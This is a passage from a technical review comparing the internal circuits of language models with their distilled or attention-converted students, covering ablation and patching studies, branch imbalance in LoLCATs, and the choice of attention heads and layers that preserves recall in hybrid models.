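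An attention map, like a probe, can pick out a component that the network doesn't use. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) found two first-layer heads with equally concentrated attention in TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data. Removing one had a large effect, but removing the other had almost none. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention maps as Sharkey and colleagues treat probes, as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention.

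Ablation can miss components that back each other up. If two heads each find "Mary" and later layers need only one of them, removing either head alone doesn't change the output. A small student without such backups will seem to rely more on each head than its teacher does, even if the two models use the same method.

### GPT-2 and its six-layer student

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared GPT-2 (12 layers, 124 million parameters) with its student DistilGPT2 (six layers, 82 million). In the main task, the models had to continue a number sequence hidden among other words, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". They scored each model by the logit difference between the correct next number and the last number given.

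To find each model's circuit, the researchers went through the layers backwards and then forwards, replacing each head and MLP with its average activation on corrupted texts. They kept a component if removing it lowered the logit difference by at least 20% of its original value, and used path patching to find the connections that mattered. Removing everything outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 19% in the teacher and 20% in the student. Removing the circuit instead left the teacher with a logit difference of −0.28, down from 6.12, and the student with −0.31, down from 3.75, so both models depended on their circuits.

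Haskins and Adams inferred the role of each important head from its attention pattern, then checked these roles with patching and probes. The table gives the change in logit difference after removing each head, with layers and heads numbered from zero.

| Role | Teacher's head | Effect of removal | Student's head | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects similar items | Layer 1, head 5 | −28% | None found | – |
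| Detects numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | −33% | Layer 2, head 4 | −88% |
| Moves numbers to the last position | Layer 7, head 11 | −42% | Layer 3, head 11 | −73% |
| Finds the next number | Layer 9, head 1 | −35% | Layer 4, head 1 | −78% |

The contrast looks larger in percentages because the student started from a lower score. In absolute terms, removing the number-detecting head lowered the teacher's score by 2.0 and the student's by 3.3. Removing the head that moves numbers lowered them by nearly equal amounts, 2.5 and 2.7.

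The student also seems to have merged some MLPs. Its layer 4 MLP resembled the teacher's MLPs in layers 9 and 10 (similarities of 0.63 and 0.69), and the correct number first emerged at these layers in both models. The teacher's layer 8 MLP pushed the answer towards repeating the last number, so removing it slightly improved the score. The student had no close match for this MLP. These comparisons use the main directions of activity in each MLP, so they assume that the two models share coordinates.

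The three surviving heads have the same numbers, 4, 11 and 1, in both models. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so unrelated heads would match on all three only about once in 1,700 cases. DistilGPT2's training resembled the procedure used for DistilBERT, which starts the student from copies of half the teacher's layers. The surviving heads are therefore probably copies that training preserved. The missing head may have been lost because its layer was not copied, whereas Haskins and Adams suggest that training removed it because it was less important.

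Copying would also explain a result in *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026), which studied the same two models. In one task, the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with an ending above 32. The teacher gave valid endings a total probability of 0.855, and the student gave them 0.750. Head 1 in the student's layer 4 had nearly the same attention pattern as head 1 in the teacher's layer 9, with a correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call this active remapping, but these are the same two heads as in the number task, so the student may have inherited the mechanism.

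The student did much worse at choosing between "Mary" and "John". The teacher preferred the right name in 94.8% of sentences and the student in 35.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also patched seven student heads at the positions of known circuit heads in GPT-2 and recovered almost nothing. But heads at the same position in the two models need not correspond. Haskins and Adams matched the teacher's head 11 in layer 4, which attends to the previous token, with head 11 in the student's layer 2, which was not one of the seven. The student's low accuracy is therefore better evidence than the patching result that the complete mechanism did not survive.

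Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured an average CKA of 0.92 between matched layers, and even the last layers scored 0.79. They computed CKA on hidden states averaged over all the tokens in each text, and the texts were children's stories. Such a score can easily miss a failure to move one name to one position.

### Which students had a hidden-state loss?

Haskins and Adams describe the training of DistilGPT2 and DistilBERT as output distillation plus an ordinary language-modelling loss. They omit the cosine loss on hidden states that Sanh, Debut and colleagues used for DistilBERT (*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, 2019). *LEAF* (2025) points out that the released code suggests this loss covers only the last layer, and *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2021) also defines it that way.

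Hugging Face's *DistilGPT2* model card describes a procedure similar to DistilBERT's. A reply in the forum thread *Distilgpt2 pre-training configuration* gives the exact loss weights as 5 for output distillation, 2 for next-token prediction and 1 for the cosine loss, so DistilGPT2 also had a hidden-state loss.

The third student, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, was trained to match only the teacher's probabilities, not its hidden states, after its developers halved the depth of Llama-3.1-8B, according to *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024). An earlier paper on the Minitron method, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), had recommended adding hidden-state losses after large cuts in depth.

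None of the three students was trained to match its teacher layer by layer, so the changes in their middle layers are not evidence that layerwise alignment fails to preserve circuits. They do suggest that matching the outputs and the direction of the final hidden state leaves earlier layers largely free to differ from the teacher's, and DistilGPT2's failure on the name task shows that a student trained this way can fail to learn a whole ability. Sanh and colleagues found that removing the cosine loss on hidden states lowered DistilBERT's average benchmark score by 1.46 points, while starting from random weights lowered it by 3.69. Inherited weights therefore probably did more than the hidden-state loss to preserve the teacher's mechanisms.

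Haskins and Adams also removed components one at a time from all three pairs of models and averaged the resulting drops on the number task.

| Teacher and student | Student's hidden-state loss | Teacher's mean drop | Student's mean drop | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, DistilGPT2 | Last layer | 3.1% | 12.2% | 0.945 |
| BERT, DistilBERT | Last layer | 6.3% | 16.9% | 0.887 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Minitron-4B | None | 0.8% | 2.2% | 0.978 |

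Each student has half as many layers as its teacher. Spreading the same work over half as many components would roughly double the mean drop, but it rose by factors of 4.0, 2.7 and 2.6, so the students seem more fragile than their size alone would suggest. The study can't show that distillation caused this, however, because it has no control trained without a teacher, and an ordinary six-layer model might be just as fragile.

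In the BERT pair, the last MLPs of teacher and student had similar activity (a similarity of 0.93) but different importance. Removing the MLP reduced the teacher's logit difference by 77% and the student's by only 5%. Neither BERT model did the task well, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The alignment score in the last column combines similarity with importance. For each teacher component, Haskins and Adams find the most similar student component and compute

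$$A=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(c_T,c_S)\in M}S(c_T,c_S)\,\big(1-|I_T(c_T)-I_S(c_S)|\big),$$

where $M$ is the set of matched pairs, $S$ is their similarity, and $I$ is the drop caused by removing a component, divided by the largest such drop in its model. On the name task, which DistilGPT2 fails, the score is still 0.918. GPT-2 has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, and most matter little for any one task. If the ten most important components disagreed completely, the other 146 could still keep the score at 0.94. Weighting each pair by its importance would make the score more informative.

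### Aligning matched heads

In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) tried to transfer a known circuit directly from a Llama 3 8B teacher to Llama students with 1 and 3 billion parameters. One task required tracking which object was in which box, and the other required working out what a character in a story believed. Earlier research had identified the teacher heads that matter for tracking objects. For the belief task, Wadhwa and colleagues found the most important heads by mean ablation.

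To pair heads, they ablated each one and compared the effects. Let $P_s$ be the student's original accuracy, $P_s(h_s)$ its accuracy without head $h_s$, and $P_t(h_t)$ the teacher's accuracy without head $h_t$. They measured both effects from the student's original accuracy and matched each student head to the teacher head with the smallest difference:

$$\big|(P_s-P_s(h_s))-(P_s-P_t(h_t))\big|=|P_t(h_t)-P_s(h_s)|.$$

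The student's original accuracy cancels out, so the method pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models with similar scores. On the object task, the teacher scored 0.85 and the 1B student 0.68, so a student head whose removal changes nothing would match a teacher head whose removal lowers accuracy by 17 points. Even if removing two heads had equally large effects, that would not show that the heads perform the same function. Wadhwa and colleagues describe the mapping as heuristic.

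Training combined a loss on the teacher's answers with $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ for each pair, computed from the heads' outputs at the final token. It updated only the selected heads, about 11% to 15% of the student's heads. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of several controls.

| Training | Objects, 1B | Objects, 3B | Beliefs, 1B | Beliefs, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
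| Teacher's answers only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Answers and randomly paired heads | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Answers and whole layers | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Answers and matched heads | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| *Teacher* | *0.85* | *0.85* | *0.76* | *0.76* |

Random pairing left the students worse than before training, so the benefit of the CKA loss depends on which heads are paired. The mapping must therefore have captured something useful, despite its weaknesses. Whole-layer alignment is a fairer control because it also pairs parts that plausibly correspond. Students trained with matched heads scored 3 points higher than those trained with whole-layer alignment on the object task, but the 3B student's advantage on the belief task was not statistically significant. These significance tests account for chance in the choice of questions but not for variation between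 training runs.

Better accuracy does not prove that the circuit transferred, so Wadhwa and colleagues examined the 1B student on new object-tracking prompts.

| Measurement | Before training | Answers only | Answers and matched heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between mapped heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation of causal importance | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

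The rise in CKA shows that the match holds on new prompts, but training optimised that score directly. The other two rows are more informative because the loss included neither attention weights nor ablation effects. For the last row, Wadhwa and colleagues used path patching to measure each head's direct effect on the output, then compared the ranking of 34 student heads with that of their teacher counterparts. The higher correlation is evidence that student heads took on roles of similar importance.

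With only 34 pairs, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.75, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The patching covered only the final stage of the circuit and did not test whether earlier heads supplied it with information in the same way. It also left out the student trained with whole-layer alignment, whose mapped heads had a CKA of 0.45, so we don't know whether aligning whole layers transfers causal roles less well than aligning heads.

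The teacher and student were both transformers from the same family, which made corresponding heads easier to find. The CKA loss uses only head outputs, so it could in principle align a Mamba-2 head with an attention head. But ablation can identify the student's relevant heads only if the student already shows a weak version of the ability, and a freshly converted student might not.

### Patching the teacher's states into the student

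Another causal test replaces the student's hidden state with the teacher's and runs the student's later layers on it. In *OPMD* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues used this test to check whether the student could use a closely matched state. They mapped a teacher's states into a student of a different width and measured accuracy on AMC, a mathematics contest. A map trained by squared error could severely disrupt the student's answers, while a map trained on the task improved them at a range of depths.

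A small average error can fall in directions that strongly affect later layers. The task-trained map's success is weaker evidence, because stitching experiments have shown that such a map can produce useful states that the receiver would never produce itself.

Shi and colleagues froze both models and trained a map that adds teacher information to the student's states to bring the student's predictions closer to the teacher's. They then trained the student to produce the improved states without the map. With Qwen3-4B as teacher, the 1.7-billion-parameter student reached 39.1% accuracy on AMC, compared with 35.3% for output distillation and 33.3% for a method that aligns the two models' states through a fixed map. Because the target is a modified version of the student's own computation, the student can match it without reproducing the teacher's mechanism.

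### A branch that contributes almost nothing

The clearest causal test of converted models comes from LoLCATs, a 2024 method that gives every layer two branches. One applies softmax attention to a short window of recent tokens, and the other applies linear attention to older ones. Training first matches the branches' combined output to the teacher's attention output, then fine-tunes the model with low-rank updates to its weights (LoRA).

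Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, switched off each branch in turn. They tested the released LoLCATs version of Llama-3.1-8B and two models they converted themselves, with a window of 64 tokens. The scores are averages over six multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would average 33.3.

| Active attention | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, released model |
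|---|---|---|---|
| *Original transformer* | *68.3* | *71.3* | *73.0* |
| Both branches | 65.5 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
| Window only | 65.6 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Linear only | 34.8 | 33.6 | 34.0 |
| Neither | 34.4 | 34.2 | 33.9 |

Removing the linear branch from the released model slightly raised its average score, while removing the window reduced the model to guessing, as if it had no attention at all. The model therefore relied almost entirely on the window for attention, though a reader who saw only the score of 71.1 might credit linear attention with replacing most of the teacher's attention.

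The result with the window alone is more important, because a linear branch that handles only older tokens could be useful and still fail by itself, especially on short questions. The branch did help on some tests. In Llama3-8B it raised the HellaSwag score from 65.1 to 71.6, and in the released model it raised MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 55.6 to 58.9 but lowered WinoGrande from 74.1 to 70.1.

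This imbalance was hard to notice on the benchmarks because many questions need little distant context, and because information can travel beyond a single window as it passes from layer to layer. With 32 layers and a window of 64 tokens, it could in principle travel about 2,000 tokens.

### Why matching a sum can leave a branch idle

Let $a$ be the teacher's attention output, $s$ the output of the window and $r$ that of the linear branch. With mixing weight $g$, the penalty is

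$$\|a-(gs+(1-g)r)\|^2.$$

The penalty depends only on the weighted sum. In the three-token example, the teacher's final output was $0.25\cdot4+0.5\cdot2+1\cdot1=3$. Suppose that a window covers the last two tokens, a linear branch covers the first, and the layer adds their outputs. With the teacher's weights, the window produces 2 and the linear branch produces 1. But if the window's weights change to 1 and 1, the window produces 3 by itself, and the linear branch can produce 0 without increasing the penalty.

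The window also learns faster at first because it uses the same softmax as the teacher. It can immediately reproduce heads that attend mostly to nearby tokens, whereas the linear branch has to learn a new function for comparing queries with keys. If distant tokens contribute a component that is perpendicular to the rest of the output and a tenth of the output's length, omitting it removes only 1% of the output's squared norm. That leaves little error to train the linear branch, even if the missing component contains the answer to a question.

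Benfeghoul and colleagues traced the fault by changing only the training target. They trained linear attention for Mistral-7B with three targets and tested the linear attention by itself, before any fine-tuning.

| Training target | Average score with linear attention alone |
|---|---|
| Teacher's attention weights | 46.9 |
| Teacher's output, from linear attention alone | 47.2 |
| Teacher's output, from the sum of both branches | 35.4 |
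| *No attention* | *34.4* |

Matching outputs worked as well as matching weights, provided linear attention had to produce the output by itself. With the summed target, linear attention learned almost nothing it could use alone. The test favours the other two targets because they trained linear attention for the task the test measured. But the result agrees with the ablations of the finished models, and halving the size of the learned feature map lowered the scores without changing the pattern.

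They proposed three remedies:

- Train linear attention alone and add the window only when the model is in use. This worked best without fine-tuning, because fine-tuning linear attention made the window less useful.
- Match attention weights with linear attention alone, then fine-tune both branches briefly. The fine-tuning has to stop early. As it continued in Llama3-8B, the score with the window alone rose while the full model's score fell.
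- Switch off the window at random during fine-tuning. In one version, the window was off 90% of the time in the first pass through the data, then 75%, then 50%. Afterwards, the window alone scored well below the two branches together.

All three recovered more than 95% of the original models' performance. Benfeghoul and colleagues conclude that making the model use its linear branch also improves accuracy. Their evidence comes only from their own conversions, and the released LoLCATs model had already recovered 97% with its linear branch almost unused.

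*Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) similarly avoids the problem by freezing the original attention and aligning each linear replacement separately with the corresponding teacher layer. The xLSTM students of Hauzenberger and colleagues match only the joint output of their recurrent mixer and windowed attention. The recurrent mixer might therefore contribute nothing, and only a branch ablation could rule this out.

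### Interventions in different sequence mixers

A student can also be designed to divide work unevenly among its heads. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* ablated the heads of Llama-3.2-1B to find those that mattered most for looking up a value by its key. It kept the top 20 as attention heads and converted the other 492 into state space heads. When heads were removed from the finished student one at a time, lookup accuracy fell below 0.7 for 11 of the 20 attention heads but only 5 of the 492 state space heads. Lookup had largely stayed in the attention heads, although removing one head at a time could miss state space heads that compensate for one another.

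Comparing causal effects between different mixers requires equivalent interventions, and interventions with the same name may not be equivalent. Mamba models compute a step size for each token, which controls how much the layer writes and forgets. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) found that an intervention called "delta zero" removes the whole step size in Mamba-1 but only the input-dependent part in Mamba-2, where a learned constant remains. A larger effect in Mamba-1 could therefore be due to a stronger intervention.

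The effect of an intervention also depends on where it is made. The study selected Mamba-2 heads whose step size responded strongly to the marker at the beginning of a text. Disturbing that response did not reproduce the effect of removing the heads' output, so the response was not the main reason the heads mattered. For a teacher and a converted student, the fairest place to intervene is the mixer's output, which has the same role in both models' blocks.

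### What matching fixes in a layer, a head or a branch

A match on a layer's output can determine more about its heads than one might expect. Write $z$ for the outputs of all heads placed end to end and $W_O$ for the matrix that turns them into the layer's output:

$$a=W_Oz.$$

In GPT-2, the 12 heads output 64 coordinates each, which together match the 768 coordinates of the residual stream, so $W_O$ is square. If $W_O$ is invertible and the student keeps the teacher's copy, identical layer outputs imply identical head outputs. In practice the layer outputs match only approximately, and if $W_O$ shrinks a direction by a factor of 100, a head's output can be off by 1 in that direction while the layer's output changes by only 0.01. If training changes $W_O$, the student's heads can also split the computation differently from the teacher's.

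CKA between whole layers constrains the student less than CKA between matched heads. The layer version in *Circuit Distillation* compares $z$ in the two models, and rotating $z$ leaves CKA unchanged even when the rotation mixes coordinates from different heads. A perfect score therefore would not show which head does which job. CKA between matched heads rules out this mixing but still allows a rotation within each head, so the student's $W_O$ must be able to work with the rotated output.

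As the three-token example showed, different mixing weights can produce identical head outputs on a given text. A patching test that changes one token's value can distinguish these weights by making their outputs differ. Causal tests are most useful when they create such differences, which ordinary training texts may rarely produce.

When two branches write to the same coordinates, matching their sum perfectly does not determine how much each branch contributes. If one branch adds a vector $v$ to its output and the other subtracts it, nothing changes downstream. Aligning each branch separately fixes their contributions at first, but the early-stopping result shows that later fine-tuning can make the student rely on the window branch again.

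Training could also target causal effects directly. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* adds an objective that trains a shallower BERT student to be a causal abstraction of its teacher, meaning that corresponding changes inside the two models should have corresponding effects on their outputs. For a converted student, one could replace a block's mixer output in both models with the output the same mixer produces on another text, then penalise any difference between the two models' predictions. Running the same replacements on new texts, in students trained with and without an ordinary alignment penalty, would test whether that penalty already makes the effects match.

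## Recall tests of converted models

Converted students most often fall behind their teachers at recall, the ability to find a particular detail in the input text. This may be because the student lacks the part of the teacher that finds such details. Several studies have tried to locate that part by keeping a few of the teacher's attention heads or layers in the student and checking which ones restore recall.

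### What recall tests measure

In key-value retrieval, the text lists pairs such as "scallops: 50", and the model must give the value for one key. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the model must report one sentence, the needle, from a long and mostly irrelevant text. Multi-key versions add decoy needles with other keys. The benchmark RULER includes needle tests at many text lengths, while SWDE tests whether a model can extract facts from real web pages. These tests are hard for a recurrent student when the question comes after the text, because the student has to select what to store before it processes the question, while an attention layer can look back at the text.

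Common-sense benchmarks hardly test recall. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, distilled Qwen2.5-3B into a student whose attention reached back only 16 tokens, and it still did well on these benchmarks. When they varied the number of full attention layers in hybrid students, common-sense scores stayed close to the teacher's with even one such layer, while RULER scores kept rising as they added more. With no attention layers, the student scored 0.12 on RULER, against 0.92 for its teacher. Raje and colleagues found a larger gap in the 1-billion-parameter Llamba, a student without attention layers that was converted with MOHAWK. It failed every needle test between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, while its teacher averaged 92.3%.

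### Ten heads out of 512

*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* builds on earlier work by the same group, which traced recall to two kinds of head working together. In a list with one pair per line, a "gather" head copies each key and its value into the line break that follows them. An "aggregate" head later finds the line break with the right key and reads out the value. State space models approximate this process through their recurrent state, while in hybrids trained from scratch, the attention heads tend to perform it.

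As the previous section described, the researchers ranked the heads of Llama-3.2-1B by removing each one and measuring accuracy on key-value retrieval. Accuracy was 6% without head 25 in layer 9 (counting from zero) and 9% without head 4 in layer 4. It was 17% without the 20th head in the ranking and 18% without the 40th, so the test hardly distinguishes heads further down. After converting all but the top heads to state space heads, they aligned hidden states and distilled outputs on 12 billion tokens.

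In the table, recovery is the student's average score as a percentage of the teacher's. The recall-heavy group consists of key-value retrieval, SWDE, LAMBADA, MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems).

| Attention heads kept | Recovery, common sense and science | Recovery, recall-heavy tests | Key-value retrieval | SWDE | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101.4 | 49.2 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 50.7 |
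| 5 | 100.1 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 66.0 | 53.6 |
| 10 | 101.3 | 95.0 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 54.2 |
| 20 | 101.9 | 95.8 | 99.3 | 72.5 | 55.0 |
| 512 | 103.0 | 98.2 | 99.4 | 75.3 | 56.0 |
| *Teacher* | *100* | *100* | *99.3* | *78.6* | *60.1* |

Keeping ten attention heads, 2% of the total, raised recovery on the recall-heavy tests to 95%. This figure is somewhat inflated because it includes key-value retrieval, the task the researchers used to choose the heads. With that task excluded, recovery rose from 66% with no attention heads to 93% with ten. Recovery rose similarly in a student of Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 52% to 96% when it kept 10 of 336 heads.

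The model with 512 heads is a control that kept all its attention through distillation. It scored 4.1 points below the teacher on LAMBADA, while the student with ten heads scored 5.9 points below. Most of that student's gap may therefore come from the training rather than from the missing heads.

The researchers also shrank the recurrent state while keeping 20 attention heads. Cutting the state size from 64 to 8 lowered recovery on the recall-heavy tests from 95.8% to 90.0%, and cutting it to 4 lowered recovery to 81.0%. Most of the loss was in key-value retrieval, which fell from 99.3% to 90.0% and then 72.6%, while SWDE fell only from 72.5% to 69.0% overall. The state space heads thus still contribute to recall, and removing one of them, in layer 9, reduced key-value accuracy to 1.6%.

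The researchers calculate that their smallest hybrid needs 11 MB of memory for a text of 4,096 tokens, compared with 134 MB for the teacher and 36 MB for a hybrid that keeps a quarter of its layers as attention. However, the 11 MB figure is for a model with ten attention heads and a state size of 8, whereas the accuracy tests at that state size used 20 heads. The 95% recovery was therefore measured on a different model from the one with the full memory saving.

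### HALO and texts of up to 256,000 tokens

HALO, the method in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, keeps some attention layers whole. It first trains a recurrent replacement for every attention layer, starting from the layer's own projections, to match the layer's output on 320 million tokens. After choosing which attention layers to keep, it distills the teacher's outputs on 1 billion tokens. Both training steps use texts of only 512 tokens. HALO then fine-tunes the model on another 1 billion tokens, using texts of 16,000 tokens.

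To choose the layers, HALO puts one replacement at a time into the intact teacher and measures recall $R_i$ and common-sense accuracy $C_i$. Each layer's score is

$$s_i=\frac{R_{\max}-R_i}{C_{\max}-C_i+\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon=10^{-6},$$

where the maxima run over all layers. A layer scores high if replacing it harms recall much more than common sense. HALO keeps the top quarter. The formula has a quirk: for the layer whose replacement leaves common sense highest, the denominator is just $\varepsilon$, so that layer will nearly always come first unless replacing it also leaves recall highest.

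The next table gives needle scores for students of Qwen3-1.7B by text length, along with an average over short benchmarks.

| Attention layers kept | Short benchmarks | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *All (teacher)* | *58.5* | *99.7* | *99.9* | *99.5* | *38.6* | *18.4* |
| HALO's choice | 55.9 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 90.6 | 79.9 | 74.3 |
| Evenly spaced | 54.0 | 78.1 | 68.2 | 73.5 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
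| None | 56.0 | 64.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student without attention scored highest of the three on short benchmarks but found almost no needles at 32,000 tokens. HALO's student scored close to the teacher up to 64,000 tokens and higher than the teacher at longer lengths.

The student cannot have inherited this advantage from the teacher, and much of it comes from a change in how the student represents word order. The teacher's attention uses rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their place in the text. HALO removes this encoding from the attention layers, adds it to the recurrent ones, and scales attention scores up as the text gets longer. A student that kept the rotary encoding in its attention layers scored about the same at 4,000 tokens, but 67.1 instead of 94.1 at 32,000 and 19.7 instead of 79.9 at 128,000.

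### Do the methods agree on what to keep?

Li and colleagues convert every attention layer, restore one, retrain briefly, and measure the KL divergence from the teacher's predictions. They repeat this for each layer and keep attention in the layers that lower the divergence most. With attention kept in a quarter of the layers, their students of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.754 and 0.863 on RULER, compared with 0.461 and 0.690 when the attention layers were evenly spaced.

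HALO's developers tried this selection rule on Qwen3-1.7B within their own training procedure. At 32,000 tokens, the layers it chose gave a needle score of 72.8, against 94.1 for the layers HALO chose. The two sets of seven layers shared only layers 21 and 25, about the overlap expected by chance (1.75 layers). HALO's top choice, layer 3, ranked 26th of 28 by the KL-guided rule, possibly because of the quirk in HALO's formula.

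The methods also measure different things. In Llama-3.2-3B, layer 0 ranked first when Li and colleagues converted layers of the intact teacher one by one, but 26th of 28 when they restored layers to a fully converted student. The teacher may depend heavily on layer 0 even though a recurrent layer can replace it well enough, or restoring layer 0 may help only if other attention layers can use its output. The restoration ranking gave much better recall than the conversion ranking, 0.754 against 0.495.

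Ranking layers by the hidden-state distance left after restoring each one gave RULER scores of 0.419 and 0.541, worse than spacing the restored layers evenly. For Qwen, eight of the top nine choices were among the last nine layers, where larger hidden states inflate the distance. The layers where a student's hidden states differ most from the teacher's are therefore a poor guide to where it loses recall.

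Even a good selection may not identify the layers that a given mixer cannot replace. Li and colleagues built Qwen students with gated linear attention, a simpler mixer than Gated DeltaNet. These students scored 0.692 with layers selected for gated linear attention and 0.841 with layers selected for Gated DeltaNet.

In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected individual heads to convert. They took pairs of texts that differed only in the needle's value, then patched each head's output from one text into the run on the other. In Qwen3-1.7B, 29 of 448 heads each accounted for at least 1% of the difference between the two answers, while 407 each accounted for less than 0.5%. Ten layers contained both a critical head and several replaceable ones, which is a reason to choose heads instead of layers. They then converted three quarters of the heads to Gated DeltaNet, choosing them in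 several ways, including at random.

| Heads kept as attention | One needle, 16K–32K | One needle, 64K–256K | Multi-key, 16K–32K | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked in the model | 98.7 | 81.7 | 38.4 | 62.7 |
| A fixed quarter of each layer | 85.6 | 62.6 | 27.4 | 62.6 |
| Random across the model | 59.4 | 33.0 | 16.6 | 62.4 |

The choice of heads clearly affects recall but hardly affects common sense. Both head-level studies also find that the teacher's recall depends on a small share of its heads, spread across many layers. There is less agreement on where these heads are. In Qwen3-1.7B, Tan and colleagues kept few heads in the first 18 layers, whereas five of the seven layers that HALO kept are among the first ten.

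A head with a small effect in the teacher may still be needed in the student. When Tan and colleagues halved the number of attention heads to 56, nearly twice the 29 critical ones, the one-needle score at the shorter lengths fell from 98.7 to 81.4. Reserving at least one attention head for every layer raised the score to 88.7, even though it meant dropping some higher-ranked heads. However, their ranking also took general ability into account, so the 56 heads may not have included all the critical ones.

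A head with a large effect in the teacher can still be replaceable. For comparison, *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* tested students of Llama-3.2-1B that kept four whole attention layers, 128 heads in all. The best student kept layers 2, 6, 10 and 14 and recovered 98.3% on the recall-heavy tests, although it retained only two of the ten top-ranked heads and neither of the top two. Another student kept layers 1, 5, 9 and 13. It also retained two of the ten, including the top-ranked head, but recovered 89.3%. Training can evidently move the lookup to other attention heads if the student keeps enough of them.

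### Is a part missing, or is the training inadequate?

A student may fail at recall because its mixers cannot do the lookup at all, its recurrent state is too small, its training was too brief, or its training texts were too short for it to learn lookups over long distances.

The effect of state size on recall is hard to separate from other factors. A fixed-size state cannot hold an arbitrarily long text, but the needle is only a sentence. The HALO student without attention found it 64% of the time at 8,000 tokens and 2% of the time at 32,000, so the state had room for the needle but rarely kept it over the longer text. The state may have filled up with other details, or the student may never have learned what to keep over such distances. Varying the state size in a student without attention, with the same training, would help distinguish these explanations. The experiment that shrank the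 state to 8 and 4 does not settle this, because its student could also use 20 attention heads.

In HALO's ablations, extending the hidden-state alignment stage from 320 million to 1.3 billion tokens, still with texts of 512 tokens, lowered the needle score at 128,000 tokens from 80.9 to 61.2. The average on short benchmarks barely changed, from 55.4 to 55.1. The extra alignment made long-range recall worse, perhaps because the new layers adapted too closely to short texts.

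Tan and colleagues kept the choice of heads fixed and varied the rest of the design. A basic hybrid scored 35.3 on one-needle tests of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Removing the rotary encoding from its attention heads and scaling their attention scores raised this to 64.7, and further changes to the gates, encodings and projections raised it to 85.6. The conversion of irreplaceable heads therefore does not fully explain the basic hybrid's low score.

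Using more tokens and longer texts in the alignment and distillation stages also helped the selected-head student, raising its multi-key score from 37.1 to 51.0. With over 15 billion tokens of filtered data, the score reached about 93, close to the teacher's 96. Each step changed the amount of training along with the text length or the data, so the results don't show which change mattered. The first step had mixed results for a layer-level hybrid, whose multi-key score rose from 24.9 to 33.9 while its one-needle score beyond 64,000 tokens fell from 85.0 to 76.6.

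The clearest evidence that training can restore recall comes from Raje and colleagues, whose method ends with training on the student's own outputs. They kept every fourth attention layer of Qwen3-4B without searching for the best ones. On needle tests from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, their student averaged 100.0% and its teacher 99.9%. HALO's student of the same teacher, with carefully chosen layers, averaged 58.0%. The retained layers alone were not enough. When Raje and colleagues replaced the other layers with short-window attention, without distillation, the model found almost no needles at 32,000 tokens.

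The training included texts of 32,000 tokens and synthetic retrieval tasks, so the student may have learned recall anew rather than kept the teacher's method. The controls that left out training on the student's own outputs were tested only on mathematics, so it is unclear which part of the training restored recall. The student also kept only 87% of its teacher's common-sense performance, whereas converted models usually lose more on recall than on common sense. The abilities a student loses therefore depend on its training as well as its mixers.

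One could trace a failed lookup to a particular mixer by patching the teacher's mixer output into the student, one converted layer at a time, on a prompt the student answers wrongly. If patching only one layer restores the right answer, that layer's mixer is failing to supply information the rest of the student can still use. If no single layer restores it, the fault may be spread over several mixers, or the later layers may no longer use the information as the teacher's do.
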